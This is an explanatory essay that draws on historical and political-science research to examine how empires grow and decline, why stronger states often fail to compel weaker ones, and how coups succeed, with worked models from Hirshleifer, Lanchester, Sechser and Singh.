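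Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), in *Empires*, cover 98 major empires over 5,000 years and find that their early growth often resembles that of bacteria with plenty of food but limited space. This pattern is a logistic curve, which starts out almost exponential and flattens as it approaches a ceiling. Nobody knows an empire's ceiling until it has stopped growing, so a good fit shows that growth stopped but doesn't explain why.

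Taagepera measures an empire's rise time as the years it took to grow from 20 to 80 percent of its maximum stable size. Russia took the longest in his 1997 data, 235 years from 1555, followed by Han China with 160. Rome, Spain, the Manchu empire and two others took 140 years each. He measures duration as the time an empire spent above half its maximum size. For 78 large polities that had run their full course, the median duration was 130 years, and only 16 lasted 300 years or more. He found no trend in duration over five millennia.

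Later figures for how long empires last depend on which empires one counts. *Growth–Decline Patterns and Durations of Empires*, another chapter of Taagepera and Nemčok's book, gives a typical duration of 180 years for the top empires, and 100 years if one includes lesser but still major states. It also offers an explanation for decline that doesn't require an outside enemy. Once an empire stops growing, the share of its people who coordinate others' work rises and the share who produce anything falls, until the empire eventually collapses.

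Empires that grew slowly did tend to last longer. Taagepera's average relationship is

$$D \approx 25\sqrt{R}$$

where $D$ is duration and $R$ is rise time, both in years. An empire with a rise time of 25 years would then last about 125, and one with a rise time of 100 would last about 250. Chase-Dunn and Zhai (2025), in *The Rise and Decline of U.S. Hegemony In Evolutionary Perspective*, likewise write that empires that came up quickly usually did not stay up long. But the correlation is weak, and 125 years is a long time. Someone worried about a rapid takeover would not be much comforted to learn that the result might last only a century or so.

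Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* describes a study by Samuel Arbesman of 41 ancient empires, which lasted 220 years on average. Their lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, which means that an old empire was about as likely to fall in any given year as a young one. This counts somewhat against the idea that costs keep accumulating inside empires, since that might be expected to put older empires in more danger, although 41 cases are too few to rule out a modest effect of age.

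The maximum size of empires has risen greatly over the long run. Taagepera measures this with an "effective number" of polities, which gives large ones more weight. A world divided between two equal states would have an effective number of 2. By land area, this number fell from perhaps a million before the first states to 24 in 1995. One of the sudden drops came around 600 BC, when Persia had begun to send messages by relay and had learned to give governors real authority without letting them become independent princes. Much later, the telegraph helped hold the overseas empires together.

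Empires grew when someone found a way to reduce the difficulties that come with size, which is evidence that those difficulties are real but not fixed. But measured by population, the effective number of states has shown no lasting decline since about AD 100. In 1800 the territory of present-day China held 37 percent of humanity, probably the largest share of any state in the last few centuries, and China did not dominate the rest of the world.

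### Why the weaker side may fight harder

Like distance and administration, a weaker rival's response can make it harder for a state to keep growing, even if the rival has no allies. The economist Jack Hirshleifer modeled this with two sides that each divide their resources between production and fighting. They put everything they produce into a common pool, and the fighting determines each side's share.

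Let $F_1$ and $F_2$ be what the two sides spend on fighting. Side 1's share of the pool is

$$p_1 = \frac{F_1^m}{F_1^m + F_2^m}$$

and side 2 gets the rest. Hirshleifer (2000), in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, calls $m$ the decisiveness parameter, and applies the same reasoning to strikes, lawsuits and crime as well as to war. If $m$ is 1, a side that spends twice as much as its opponent gets twice as large a share. If $m$ is 3, it gets eight times as large a share.

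Suppose the strong side has 900 units of resources and the weak side has 100, and that each unit not spent on fighting produces one unit of output. (These numbers are an illustration and do not come from Hirshleifer.) Each side chooses the amount of fighting that gives it the most income, given what the other side does. With $m = 1$, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The weak side puts all 100 units into fighting. If it produced something with a unit instead, it would keep only its share of the output, and it gains more by using that unit to enlarge its share of what the strong side produces.
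2. The pool is then $900 - F_1$, and the strong side chooses $F_1$ to maximise $\frac{F_1}{F_1 + 100}(900 - F_1)$.
3. Setting the derivative to zero gives $F_1^2 + 200F_1 = 90{,}000$, so $F_1$ is about 216.
4. The pool is about 684. The strong side gets 216/316 of it, or about 468, and the weak side gets about 216.

A lead of 9 to 1 has shrunk to about 2.2 to 1. The weak side has more than doubled what it started with, and the strong side has lost almost half.

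With $m = 3$ the weak side again spends everything on fighting. The strong side's best choice now solves $F_1^4 + 4{,}000{,}000F_1 = 2{,}700{,}000{,}000$, which gives about 208. It spends slightly less than before, but its share is now almost 90 percent. The pool is about 692, so the two sides end up with about 623 and 69. Doing the same calculation for other values of $m$ gives these results:

| Decisiveness ($m$) | Strong side's fighting | Weak side's fighting | Final incomes | Final ratio |
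|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 216 | 100 | 468 and 216 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 2 | 224 | 100 | 564 and 112 | 5.0 to 1 |
| 3 | 208 | 100 | 623 and 69 | 9.0 to 1 |
| 4 | 192 | 100 | 659 and 48 | 13.7 to 1 |

The first two rows show what Hirshleifer (1991) calls the paradox of power. Poorer contenders often improve their position relative to richer ones because they have good reason to put more of their resources into fighting. The richer side gains relative to the poorer only if decisiveness is high enough, which in this example requires an $m$ of slightly more than 3.

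A smaller lead can disappear. With resources of 750 and 250 and $m = 1$, each side spends 250 on fighting and ends up with 250. If the strong side spent more on fighting, the extra would come out of a pool that it mostly supplies itself.

Hirshleifer thought the paradox could help explain why democracies redistribute income from the rich to the poor, and in 1998 he, Yvonne Durham and Vernon Smith found support for the paradox in a laboratory experiment. It may be less common between groups. *The paradox and non-paradox of power for groups* (Hausken 2012) models strong and weak fighters who sort themselves into groups that compete both internally and with each other. In this model, the paradox occurs only with a particular combination of decisiveness within and between the groups, and Hausken describes the opposite result as more common.

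The model also describes politics inside a country better than it describes most wars, because it assumes that everything both sides produce goes into a common pool. Chu could not put all its resources into soldiers and live off Qin's harvest. If each side kept most of what it produced and fought only over a border province, the weaker side would have to grow its own food and could not fight as hard. Poorer states sometimes devote a much larger share of their income to war than richer ones do, as North Vietnam did against the United States. But they do it because they care more about the outcome, which is a different mechanism from Hirshleifer's.

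### When rivals stop being rivals

In the example, the two sides fight once, over income. If they fight repeatedly over the land and people that produce the income, the winner of one round starts the next with more. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) examines when a group of rivals can survive such repeated fighting. He defines "anarchy" as a situation where rivals can seize and defend resources with no higher authority to stop them, as among great powers or the gangs of Prohibition-era Chicago. He finds that anarchy can last only if $m$ is low enough that returns to fighting effort diminish strongly, and if everyone's income stays above the minimum needed to survive.

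A simplified version shows why decisiveness, $m$, matters so much. Suppose both sides always spend the same fraction of their resources on fighting, and each round decides how they divide all the resources for the next. If one side starts with $r$ times as much as the other, after one round it has $r^m$ times as much. With $m = 0.5$, a 9 to 1 lead becomes 3 to 1 and then 1.7 to 1. With $m = 1$, the lead never changes. With $m = 2$, it becomes 81 to 1 and then 6,561 to 1, so the weaker side has almost nothing after two rounds.

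So the dividing line for $m$ in this version is 1, as it was for the exponent $a$ in the growth equation. It is lower than the 3 in the earlier example because the weak side no longer puts a larger fraction of its resources into fighting, and because any advantage now carries over into the next round.

The survival condition can end a rivalry even when $m$ is low. If the incomes of 468 and 216 from the first example became the next round's resources, with $m$ still at 1, both sides would end that round equal, with about 171 each. Their combined income would have fallen from a possible 1,000 to 342 in two rounds. If either side needed 200 to feed its people, it would not survive.

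Wars vary greatly in how decisive they are, so the same lead in resources might achieve very little in one decade and win a war outright in another. On the Western Front in 1915, an attacker with many more men and guns might gain only a few kilometres. In May 1940 the two sides in the west were fairly evenly matched in numbers, yet Germany defeated France in six weeks.

### The advantages of being large

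An argument from the First World War suggests that battle itself can be very decisive. In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations for two forces that shoot at each other. Suppose there are $A$ soldiers on one side and $B$ on the other, each able to aim at any enemy, and that each side's losses per minute are proportional to the number of enemies still shooting:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -bB, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -aA$$

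Here $a$ and $b$ are how effective each side's soldiers are. The quantity $aA^2 - bB^2$ stays constant throughout the battle, so a force's strength is its soldiers' effectiveness times the square of their number, which is known as Lanchester's square law. The number is squared because a larger force inflicts more losses and also spreads the enemy's fire over more people.

If 1,000 soldiers fight 500 equally good ones to the finish, about 866 survive, since 866² is roughly 1,000² − 500². If the survivors then fight a second force of 500, about 707 remain. But if the two forces of 500 had fought together, the battle would have been even. An army therefore benefits much more from its size when it can fight its enemies separately, as Qin did when its rivals failed to combine. The advantage of numbers is much smaller in hand-to-hand fighting, where each soldier can face only one opponent at a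 time and 1,000 against 500 would leave about 500.

Johnson and MacKay (2015) introduce Lanchester's laws with the Wagon Box Fight of 1867. About thirty soldiers and civilians, behind a ring of wagon boxes and armed with new rifles that they could reload quickly, held off a surprise attack by Crazy Horse and hundreds of Lakota warriors. Under the square law, a force outnumbered ten to one needs soldiers a hundred times as effective to match its opponent. The rifles alone did not make that much difference, but the boxes protected the defenders from enemy fire, so the conditions for the square law did not hold. Outnumbered generals usually try to avoid those conditions.

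Size also helps before a war begins, because a large state can spread fixed costs over a bigger budget. A weapons programme that costs 50 units takes less than 6 percent of the resources of a state that has 900, but half the resources of a state that has 100. If the programme costs at least 150, the smaller state cannot develop the weapon. Captured resources add to the larger state's advantage, provided it can use them before they cost more to hold than they bring in.

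The model in Papazyan (2026) reaches almost the opposite conclusion from the paradox of power. Families compete over many generations by accumulating power, an asset that raises their chance of winning conflicts over resources. In large societies, a few families generally end up with most of the power and resources when nothing checks the competition. This result probably differs from Hirshleifer's (1991) largely because power accumulates in Papazyan's model, whereas fighting effort in Hirshleifer's is used once and is then gone. Real armies are somewhere in between, because a state can use the same fortress for decades but has to pay its soldiers every month.

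## Why can a superpower not dictate terms?

Hirshleifer's and Lanchester's models describe two sides that take things from each other or destroy each other's forces. But governments often want something that requires the other side's cooperation, such as a signature on a treaty, an honest election or access to a laboratory. In 1968 the United States had about half a million troops in Vietnam and enough nuclear weapons to destroy every city in the North, but it could not get the government in Hanoi to give up the war.

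The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence, which aims to stop someone from starting something, from compellence, which aims to make them change what they are already doing or hand over what they already have. Most scholars think compellence is harder, and *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects several of their explanations. The state making the demand has to move first, which makes its threat less believable. People also try harder to keep what they have than to gain more, and they find it more humiliating to give in to a demand than to leave a neighbour alone.

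### Why a weaker state might refuse

The weaker side often cares more about the outcome. Suppose a war over some territory would do 10 units of damage to a strong state and 50 to a weak one, and that the territory is worth 5 units to the strong state and 100 to the weak one. The strong state would do five times as much damage as it suffered. But it would lose more by carrying out a threat of war than it could gain, and the weak state would rather take the damage than give in.

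A weak state that can work this out has little reason to believe the threat. Very destructive weapons do not solve the problem, because few people would believe a threat to destroy a city over a fishing dispute. Carrying out such a threat may also destroy what the strong state wanted. For example, bombing Moscow in 1946 would not have produced a free election in Warsaw.

A government that believes the threat may still refuse, because it expects further demands if it concedes. Let $D$ be the cost of meeting the present demand, $F$ the cost of the demands that might follow, $q$ the probability that they do follow, and $W$ the cost of refusing and fighting. The government should concede if

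$$D + qF < W$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that $D$ is 10, $F$ is 60, $W$ is 40 and $q$ is 0.4. The government expects to lose 34 by conceding, which is less than the 40 it would lose in a war, so it gives in. Now suppose the challenger doubles its army. War would be worse, so $W$ rises to 50, but further demands also become more likely, so $q$ rises to 0.8. The government now expects to lose 58 by conceding, so it fights. The challenger's threat fails because its larger army raised the expected loss from conceding by more than the loss from war.

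The challenger could avoid this by asking for less or by offering something in return. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser, 2010) argues that strong states are especially likely to offer too little, because they underestimate how much a reputation for giving in would hurt the target.

His example is Finland in 1939. That October Stalin demanded that Finland move its border on the Karelian Isthmus back to within 20 miles of the city of Viipuri and destroy all its fortifications there. According to Quillette's *Stopped Cold* (2021), he and his foreign minister Molotov fully expected the Finns to accept. Stalin offered about twice as much land farther north in exchange, but the land he wanted included the defences Finland would need against his next demand. Czechoslovakia had given up its own fortified border a year earlier and lost its independence within six months.

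Finland refused, and the Soviet Union invaded on 30 November. In the peace of March 1940 Finland gave up about a tenth of its territory, which was more than Stalin had asked for. But the war killed well over 100,000 Soviet soldiers, and Finland stayed independent. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had accepted Soviet demands for military bases in autumn 1939, and the Soviet Union annexed all three the following summer, so it is hard to say that the Finns were wrong about $q$.

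Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that to coerce someone, you have to convince them both that you will punish them if they refuse and that you will leave them alone if they comply. More power makes the threat easier to believe but the promise harder to believe, so powerful states need a reputation for restraint. Their evidence comes from a survey that asked Americans about an imaginary dispute with China, which is quite different from a cabinet deciding whether to go to war. *Coercion, Survival, and War*, a study of American coercion, describes a simpler mistake, in which policymakers demanded so much that conceding would itself have been dangerous for the target.

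A state that cannot get agreement can send soldiers to seize a bridge or an oil field. But governing a population requires people who live among it, speak its language and notice when someone disobeys. The number of soldiers needed depends mostly on how many inhabitants cooperate. Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, notes that France held Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of only 15,000. After the Vietnamese took up arms in 1946, an expeditionary force of nearly 200,000 could not hold it.

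### How often threats work

Sechser's dataset contains 210 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one state explicitly demanded that another change something and threatened military force if it did not. The target complied fully in 87 of them, or 41.4 percent. The table shows the rate of full compliance by who made the threat and how.

| State making the threat | Number of threats | Target complied in full |
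|---|---|---|
| Spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
| Did not spend more | 47 | 59.6% |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target had none | 33 | 18.2% |
| Had no such nuclear advantage | 177 | 45.8% |
| Mobilised troops or made another show of force | 162 | 50.0% |
| Made no show of force | 48 | 12.5% |

Threats by stronger states appear less likely to work, but this may be partly because of which threats states choose to make. A weak state will probably threaten a stronger one only when it has an unusually good reason to expect success, whereas a strong state can risk threats that are less likely to work. Strong states may also get many of the easier concessions without threatening anyone, and the dataset doesn't include those. Sechser warns that simple comparisons like these cannot replace a fuller analysis.

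The definition of success is also strict. Partial compliance counts as failure, and so does a case where the target refused and then lost the war. Saddam Hussein rejected the American demand to leave Kuwait in 1990, and the United States and its allies drove his army out in 1991. The dataset counts this as a failed threat, though the United States got what it wanted. It also leaves out threats between states already at war, so it doesn't count Japan's surrender in 1945. The figures suggest that a strong state's threats often fail and that it must then choose between fighting and giving up. They are poor evidence that power makes states less able to get their way.

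The six successes of nuclear states against non-nuclear ones were Soviet threats against France over Suez in 1956 and against Czechoslovakia in 1968, and American threats against the Dominican Republic in 1961 and against Haiti, Yugoslavia and Iraq in the 1990s. According to Sechser, only the Suez threat could plausibly have involved nuclear weapons. It is doubtful that they explain even that success, because the United States was also pressing Britain and France to withdraw, and refused to support the pound until Britain did.

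In a crisis between two nuclear-armed states, it is unclear whether having the larger arsenal helps. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig found that the state with more warheads tended to win. In a draft critique, *Survivability not Superiority*, Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013) corrected errors in his data and found that the result depended heavily on how a few variables were classified.

### Why strong states lose small wars

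Wars between very unequal sides are a second test of how much resources matter. Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, measured a side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, and looked at wars since 1800 in which one side was at least ten times as powerful as the other. The results by period are from the later book of the same title.

| Period | Wars | Won by the stronger side |
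|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 34 | 88.2% |
| 1850–99 | 78 | 79.5% |
| 1900–49 | 43 | 65.1% |
| 1950–99 | 43 | 48.8% |

The stronger side went from winning almost nine wars in ten to winning slightly fewer than half. The best-known explanation for such defeats is Mack's. The insurgents in Vietnam or Algeria could not invade the United States or France, so the war was total for them and limited for their opponents. A government whose survival is not at stake cannot fully mobilise. Even at the peak of the war in Vietnam, only about a quarter of 1 percent of Americans were serving there. As casualties and spending grow, people at home begin to ask what the war is for, and the insurgents can win by holding out until the other side gives up.

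In this account, battles matter mostly for their effect on politics. Only 3 percent of the French forces in Indochina fought at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, but the defeat destroyed the French government's ability to continue the war. In 1957 the French army broke the rebels' organisation in Algiers, but its use of torture helped turn people in France against the war. Algeria was independent within five years, even though France had deployed 400,000 men.

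Arreguín-Toft raises three objections to Mack's explanation. First, strong states sometimes care a great deal about small wars. Britain fought two tiny republics in South Africa from 1899 to 1902 because it had persuaded itself that the route to India, and so the whole empire, depended on winning. Second, Mack's explanation does not explain why some unequal wars end quickly, before anyone at home has time to tire of them. Third, if a large gap in power always makes the strong side care less, the strong side should have lost about as often in 1830 as in 1970.

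Arreguín-Toft argues that the outcome depends on how the two sides' strategies match. If both armies fight conventional battles, the stronger one wins quickly. If the weaker side turns to guerrilla warfare against an army prepared for conventional battle, the war drags on and the political pressure Mack describes has time to build. The stronger side can also defeat guerrillas by systematically attacking civilians, which Arreguín-Toft calls barbarism. *Rage Against the Machines* (2009) instead attributes strong armies' defeats by insurgents to their reliance on vehicles. Soldiers in nineteenth-century armies learned who the insurgents were through contact with local people, and modern mechanised forces have much less of that contact.

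The counts deserve some caution. Power is measured as population times army size, so a state can reach a ten-to-one advantage with a little over three times its opponent's population and army, which most people would not call overwhelming. The measure also leaves out distance and technology. Many nineteenth-century wars were colonial conquests, in which European governments could pick opponents they expected to beat and recruit local allies against them. If the mix of wars changed, the trend does not necessarily mean that the same strong state would do worse in the same war today. "Losing" here usually means withdrawing without achieving the war's aims, and none of these governments lost its own capital.

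### Afghanistan, 2001–21

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States demanded that the Taliban, who governed most of Afghanistan, hand over Osama bin Laden and close his training camps. They refused. American aircraft, a few hundred special forces soldiers and CIA officers, and the Taliban's Afghan enemies overthrew them in about two months.

The publisher's description of Arreguín-Toft (2005) treats Afghanistan as a war that the United States won in a few months. The book's overall total seems to count it as a win too. The percentages in the table imply that the strong side won 141 of 198 wars, while the total for 1800–2003 is 71.5 percent of 200 wars, or 143 wins. The two additional wars are Afghanistan and Iraq, so the book must have counted both as wins.

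But the United States also wanted a friendly Afghan government that could survive without it. At their peak around 2011, it and its allies had about 130,000 troops there, fewer than five for every thousand inhabitants. They could win almost any battle, but they could not make enough Afghans willing to fight for the government in Kabul. In February 2020 the United States agreed to withdraw in exchange for Taliban promises about terrorism. The Taliban retook Kabul on 15 August 2021, before the last American soldiers had left. Whether the war counts as a success depends on the year in which it is judged and on which American aim it is judged against.

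### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–49

During its four-year nuclear monopoly, the United States also produced roughly half of the world's industrial output, and no enemy could reach its cities. If a lead in resources were ever enough to dictate terms, it should have been enough then.

The arsenal was much smaller than people at the time assumed. The table gives commonly cited figures from declassified records, but some other published counts are higher, especially for 1947 and 1948.

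| Year | Bombs | What happened between Washington and Moscow |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | A foreign ministers' conference in London ends without agreement |
| 1946 | 9 | Soviet troops leave Iran; Moscow rejects the American plan for atomic control |
| 1947 | 13 | Polish Communists win a rigged election |
| 1948 | 50 | Communists take power in Prague; the Soviet Union blockades West Berlin |
| 1949 | 170 | Moscow lifts the blockade in May and tests its own bomb in August |

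The early atomic bombs weighed about 4.5 tonnes each, and a team of several dozen people needed around two days to assemble one. Through 1948 only about thirty B-29 bombers could carry them, all from a single unit in New Mexico. The planes could not fly from the United States to Moscow and back, so they would have needed bases in Britain or the Middle East. Their crews would also have had to get past Soviet fighters and find many of their targets with poor maps.

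The United States wanted the Soviet Union to allow free elections in Poland, Romania and Bulgaria, as Stalin had promised at Yalta, and to agree to a settlement that would keep Germany from being divided. In 1946 it also proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control all dangerous atomic activity and could punish violators without a Soviet veto. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and expected the Western countries to outvote it in any such authority, so it rejected the plan.

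James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, hoped the atomic bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. At the London conference in September 1945, Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, joked about the bomb and conceded nothing. A year later Stalin said publicly that atomic bombs could frighten people with weak nerves but could not decide a war, though he had already privately ordered his scientists to build one as fast as possible.

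The United States did better where it wanted to keep Stalin from gaining more. Moscow dropped its demand for bases at the Turkish Straits. It did not shoot down the aircraft that supplied West Berlin for eleven months, and it ended the blockade without getting the Western powers to leave. The Soviet withdrawal from Iran looks more like compellence. Truman later claimed to have sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one. Stalin also had a promise of Iranian oil when he pulled his troops out, though Iran's parliament cancelled it the next year. Sechser's list is consistent with this record, since its earliest success by a nuclear state against a non-nuclear one dates from 1956.

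The United States achieved almost nothing with its nuclear monopoly in Eastern Europe, where Soviet soldiers were already in place. By the time the monopoly ended, Communists ruled Poland, Romania, Bulgaria, Hungary and Czechoslovakia.

Some people wanted the United States to exploit its monopoly on the atomic bomb while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project that built the bomb, wrote in 1945 that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it joined an international authority, and expected the Soviets to give in. Winston Churchill, then in opposition, privately told American officials in 1948 that they should force a showdown before the Russians had a bomb. Several air force officers agreed.

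Truman never adopted any of this, partly for military reasons. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that the existing war plan, which called for dropping 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities, would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. The committee did not expect this to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. The United States had cut its forces from about 12 million to about 1.5 million in the two years after World War II, so it could not have stopped that advance either.

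The other reasons were political and moral. Most Americans would have found an unprovoked attack abhorrent, as the government's strategy paper NSC-68 said when it rejected preventive war in 1950. European allies would have faced another occupation. Washington also thought it had more time, because its intelligence agencies considered 1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb.

### Too weak, or unwilling?

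The monopoly may have been too weak for the United States to dictate terms in these years, or it may have been strong enough and the United States chose not to use it. Readers argued about this in the comments under KatjaGrace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on decisive strategic advantage. One thought that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and then replacing its bombs before the Soviet Union could recover. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from far heavier losses in 1941–42, and that Stalin would probably have responded by taking the rest of Europe.

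The second commenter has the stronger argument for the first few years. Germany's invasion killed around 27 million Soviet citizens, ten times the Harmon committee's upper estimate, and the government did not surrender. With 9 or 13 bombs, the United States could have done far less damage than the committee assumed. Stalin also had spies with access to information on American bomb production, so he probably knew that the arsenal was small. An American ultimatum over Poland in 1946 would most likely have failed.

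This is less clear by 1949. American production was rising quickly, to about 300 bombs in 1950, and the Soviet Union still had almost no way to strike the United States. A government willing to keep bombing for several years might eventually have destroyed the Soviet state. It would then have had to occupy a ruined country of some 180 million people, or keep watch from outside and bomb again whenever someone started rebuilding.

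The United States was also weak partly by choice. Bomb production was slow because the plutonium reactors had technical problems, but also because Truman and Congress wanted to cut military spending. They could have kept more soldiers in Europe, too. A government that wanted world domination would have made different decisions in 1945 and been in a different position by 1949.

In the same discussion, another commenter noted that the United States would have refused even odds of dominating the world or being destroyed, and that a less cautious actor might accept them. That seems right. The monopoly is therefore good evidence that a few dozen bombs and a strong economy do not by themselves make other countries obey, but weaker evidence about what an actor with the same lead, without Truman's scruples or voters to answer to, could have taken by force.

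### Greenland, January 2026

A recent dispute involved an even larger gap in power. Donald Trump wanted the United States to own Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark, and had refused for months to rule out taking it by force. On 17 January 2026 he threatened eight European countries with tariffs of 10 percent, rising to 25 percent in June, until they agreed to a sale. Four days later he said he would not use force, announced the outline of an agreement with NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, and then withdrew the tariff threat.

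Denmark agreed that month to discuss Arctic security, but not to give up sovereignty. A 1951 treaty already allowed the United States to keep forces in Greenland, so agreeing to talks was a small concession. Denmark could not have defended the island against an American invasion, but an invasion would have damaged American alliances and trade and met opposition in Congress. Those consequences protected Greenland. Because Trump withdrew his threats, nobody knows whether Denmark would have held out against a more determined attempt.

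### Where superpowers got their way

Superpowers succeed fairly often when their soldiers can achieve the aim without the other side's cooperation. The political scientist Patricia Sullivan classified the aims of powerful states in their wars and interventions by how much success depended on that cooperation. According to the summary on the Scholars Strategy Network page *Patricia L. Sullivan*, major powers succeeded in 75 percent of the interventions whose aims they could achieve by brute force, and these lasted 15 months on average. When the aim depended on the target's compliance, they succeeded in fewer than half, and the interventions lasted 36 months on average.

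A later study by Sullivan and Michael Koch covered 126 wars that great powers fought after the Second World War. World Politics Review's *Under the Influence* reports that they almost always succeeded when they tried to overthrow a government or defend an ally, but succeeded less than a third of the time when they tried to impose a policy. The exact percentages depend on how one classifies aims that changed during a war, but the gap is large in both studies. The same pattern appears in the American success in Kuwait and failure in Vietnam, and in Afghanistan, where the United States succeeded in the first two months and failed over the next twenty years. An actor that wanted only the land and had no use for the people on it would mostly face the easier kind of task.

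*Power play*, a University of Georgia article about an earlier version of this research, reports that during the Iraq War, Sullivan's model put the United States' chance of success at about 26 percent and the war's expected duration at 10 years. She said that killing insurgents would not help much while the population kept replacing them.

Threats can also work when the demand is limited and the state making it offers something in return. In October 1962 the Soviet Union agreed to remove its nuclear missiles from Cuba. In exchange, the United States promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to take its own missiles out of Turkey. Khrushchev could tell his colleagues that he had gained something. Sechser thinks strong states tend to neglect roughly this kind of compensation.

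The most ambitious successes came after total victory. The United States rewrote Japan's constitution, broke up its army and redistributed its farmland. It needed several hundred thousand soldiers at the start, and it kept the emperor and governed through the existing Japanese ministries, whose officials carried out most of its orders.

The Soviet Union controlled much of Eastern Europe for more than forty years. It had troops in or near most of the countries it controlled and sent them into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, but local party officials and secret police handled daily government. Yugoslavia's Communists had come to power largely through their own army, and they had no Soviet garrison. When Stalin tried to make them obey in 1948, they defied him and stayed in power. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev made it clear that Soviet soldiers would no longer rescue Eastern Europe's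 other Communist governments. Most of them fell within months, although the Soviet Union still had thousands of nuclear weapons.

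## Why does it take individuals years to control a country?

A ruler controls a country only while enough officers, officials and allies obey him, and they can stop suddenly. Nicolae Ceaușescu had run Communist Romania for 24 years when a crowd in Bucharest booed him during a speech on 21 December 1989. The army changed sides the next day, and soldiers executed him on the 25th.

Getting people to obey usually takes a long time, though some stages are much faster than others. Someone who wants to rule must first reach a position from which he can take power, such as the command of a regiment or the leadership of a large party. Seizing power may then take only an afternoon, but he still has to consolidate it afterward.

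In Niger, General Abdourahamane Tchiani had commanded the presidential guard for twelve years when he deposed President Mohamed Bazoum in July 2023, according to allAfrica's *The Palace Guard Against the Trenches*. The coup took about two days. Three years later, on 29 August 2026, soldiers fought his forces in the capital for several hours, which allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) calls the most significant challenge since he took power. Depending on what counts as gaining power, it took Tchiani two days or twelve years, or he has not fully gained it yet.

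### Getting close enough to try

*Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2026) found that most people who led coups between 1950 and 2020 were soldiers, and that high-ranking officers were the largest group among them. Becoming a colonel takes about two decades in most armies. A lieutenant cannot speed this up much, because promotion depends on vacancies and on the opinion of superiors, who have reasons to keep anyone too ambitious away from the capital.

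But long service is not always necessary. Eschenauer-Engler and Herre also found that mid- and low-ranking soldiers led a substantial share of coups. Samuel Doe was a 28-year-old master sergeant when he and fewer than twenty other soldiers killed Liberia's president in April 1980, and he ruled for the next ten years. Higher rank does improve the odds, however. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh found that coup attempts led from the top of an army succeeded at least twice as often as attempts from the bottom.

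### About half of coup attempts succeed

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) provides the standard count of coups. It defines a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state apparatus to remove the chief executive, and counts the attempt as a success if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. Powell and Thyne admit that the seven-day threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but it does mean that cases like the Soviet coup of August 1991, whose leaders deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days, count as failures.

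Powell and Thyne's original dataset had 457 coup attempts, of which 227 succeeded. A later version has 491 attempts and 245 successes, so the success rate is still almost exactly 50 percent. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) still put the total at more than 490. Powell and Thyne added the attempt in Niger at the end of August and announced larger updates that will substantially revise the data.

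Another dataset, the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, lists 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts between 1945 and early 2026, a success rate of 54 percent. It also lists 281 conspiracies that never led to an attempt. Counting those as failures lowers the rate to 41 percent. The true rate for plots must be lower, because an unknown number of plotters gave up without being noticed. Powell and Thyne exclude plots, partly because governments invent them to justify arresting people.

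About half of coup attempts succeed, which is a high rate for an attempt to take over a country. But the average country has had only about one attempt every 25 years, and most of the people who try already command troops and think they will win. The 50 percent success rate is therefore a poor guide to the chances of an arbitrary captain who wants to be president.

### Why soldiers join the side they expect to win

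Singh, who studied the coups and coup attempts in Ghana in detail, argues that soldiers very much want to avoid both fighting one another and being on the losing side, so each of them tries to work out what the others will do. He thinks a coup is mostly neither a small battle, won by the side with more soldiers, nor a kind of election within the army, won by the side that more soldiers prefer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an officer who backs the losing side in a coup suffers a loss of 100 (prison, or worse), and one who backs the winner loses nothing. An officer who prefers the government would also feel bad about betraying it, which we can count as a further loss of 10. If he believes the coup will succeed with probability $p$, his expected loss is $100(1-p)+10$ if he joins and $100p$ if he stays loyal, so he joins once $p$ is above 0.55. By the same calculation, an officer who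 prefers the plotters, and would lose 10 by opposing them, joins once $p$ is above 0.45. If the two officers agree on the coup's chances, they act differently only when they put $p$ between 0.45 and 0.55.

Both "everyone obeys the president" and "everyone obeys the plotters" are therefore stable, and the plotters have to move the army from the first to the second. In Filan's *46*, a podcast interview, the researcher Tom Davidson summarises Singh's view of how they do this. They seize the radio station and announce, without exaggerating too much, that the senior generals support them and the old government is finished. They also occupy a few well-known buildings to make the announcement look true. Each officer who hears the broadcast knows that the other officers have heard it too. If nobody contradicts it, that is further evidence that the coup has won.

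A plotter can also call the commanders together and tell them that everyone present has agreed to a coup. Some may have agreed and others may only have given vague answers, but nobody wants to be the first to object. This is probably one reason why generals succeed at coups more often than sergeants, who cannot call such a meeting.

A minority can win this way even if most of the army would rather keep the government, as long as those soldiers don't know they are the majority. In Davidson's example, a plotter with a tenth of the army can succeed if the other nine tenths are unsure of one another and do nothing.

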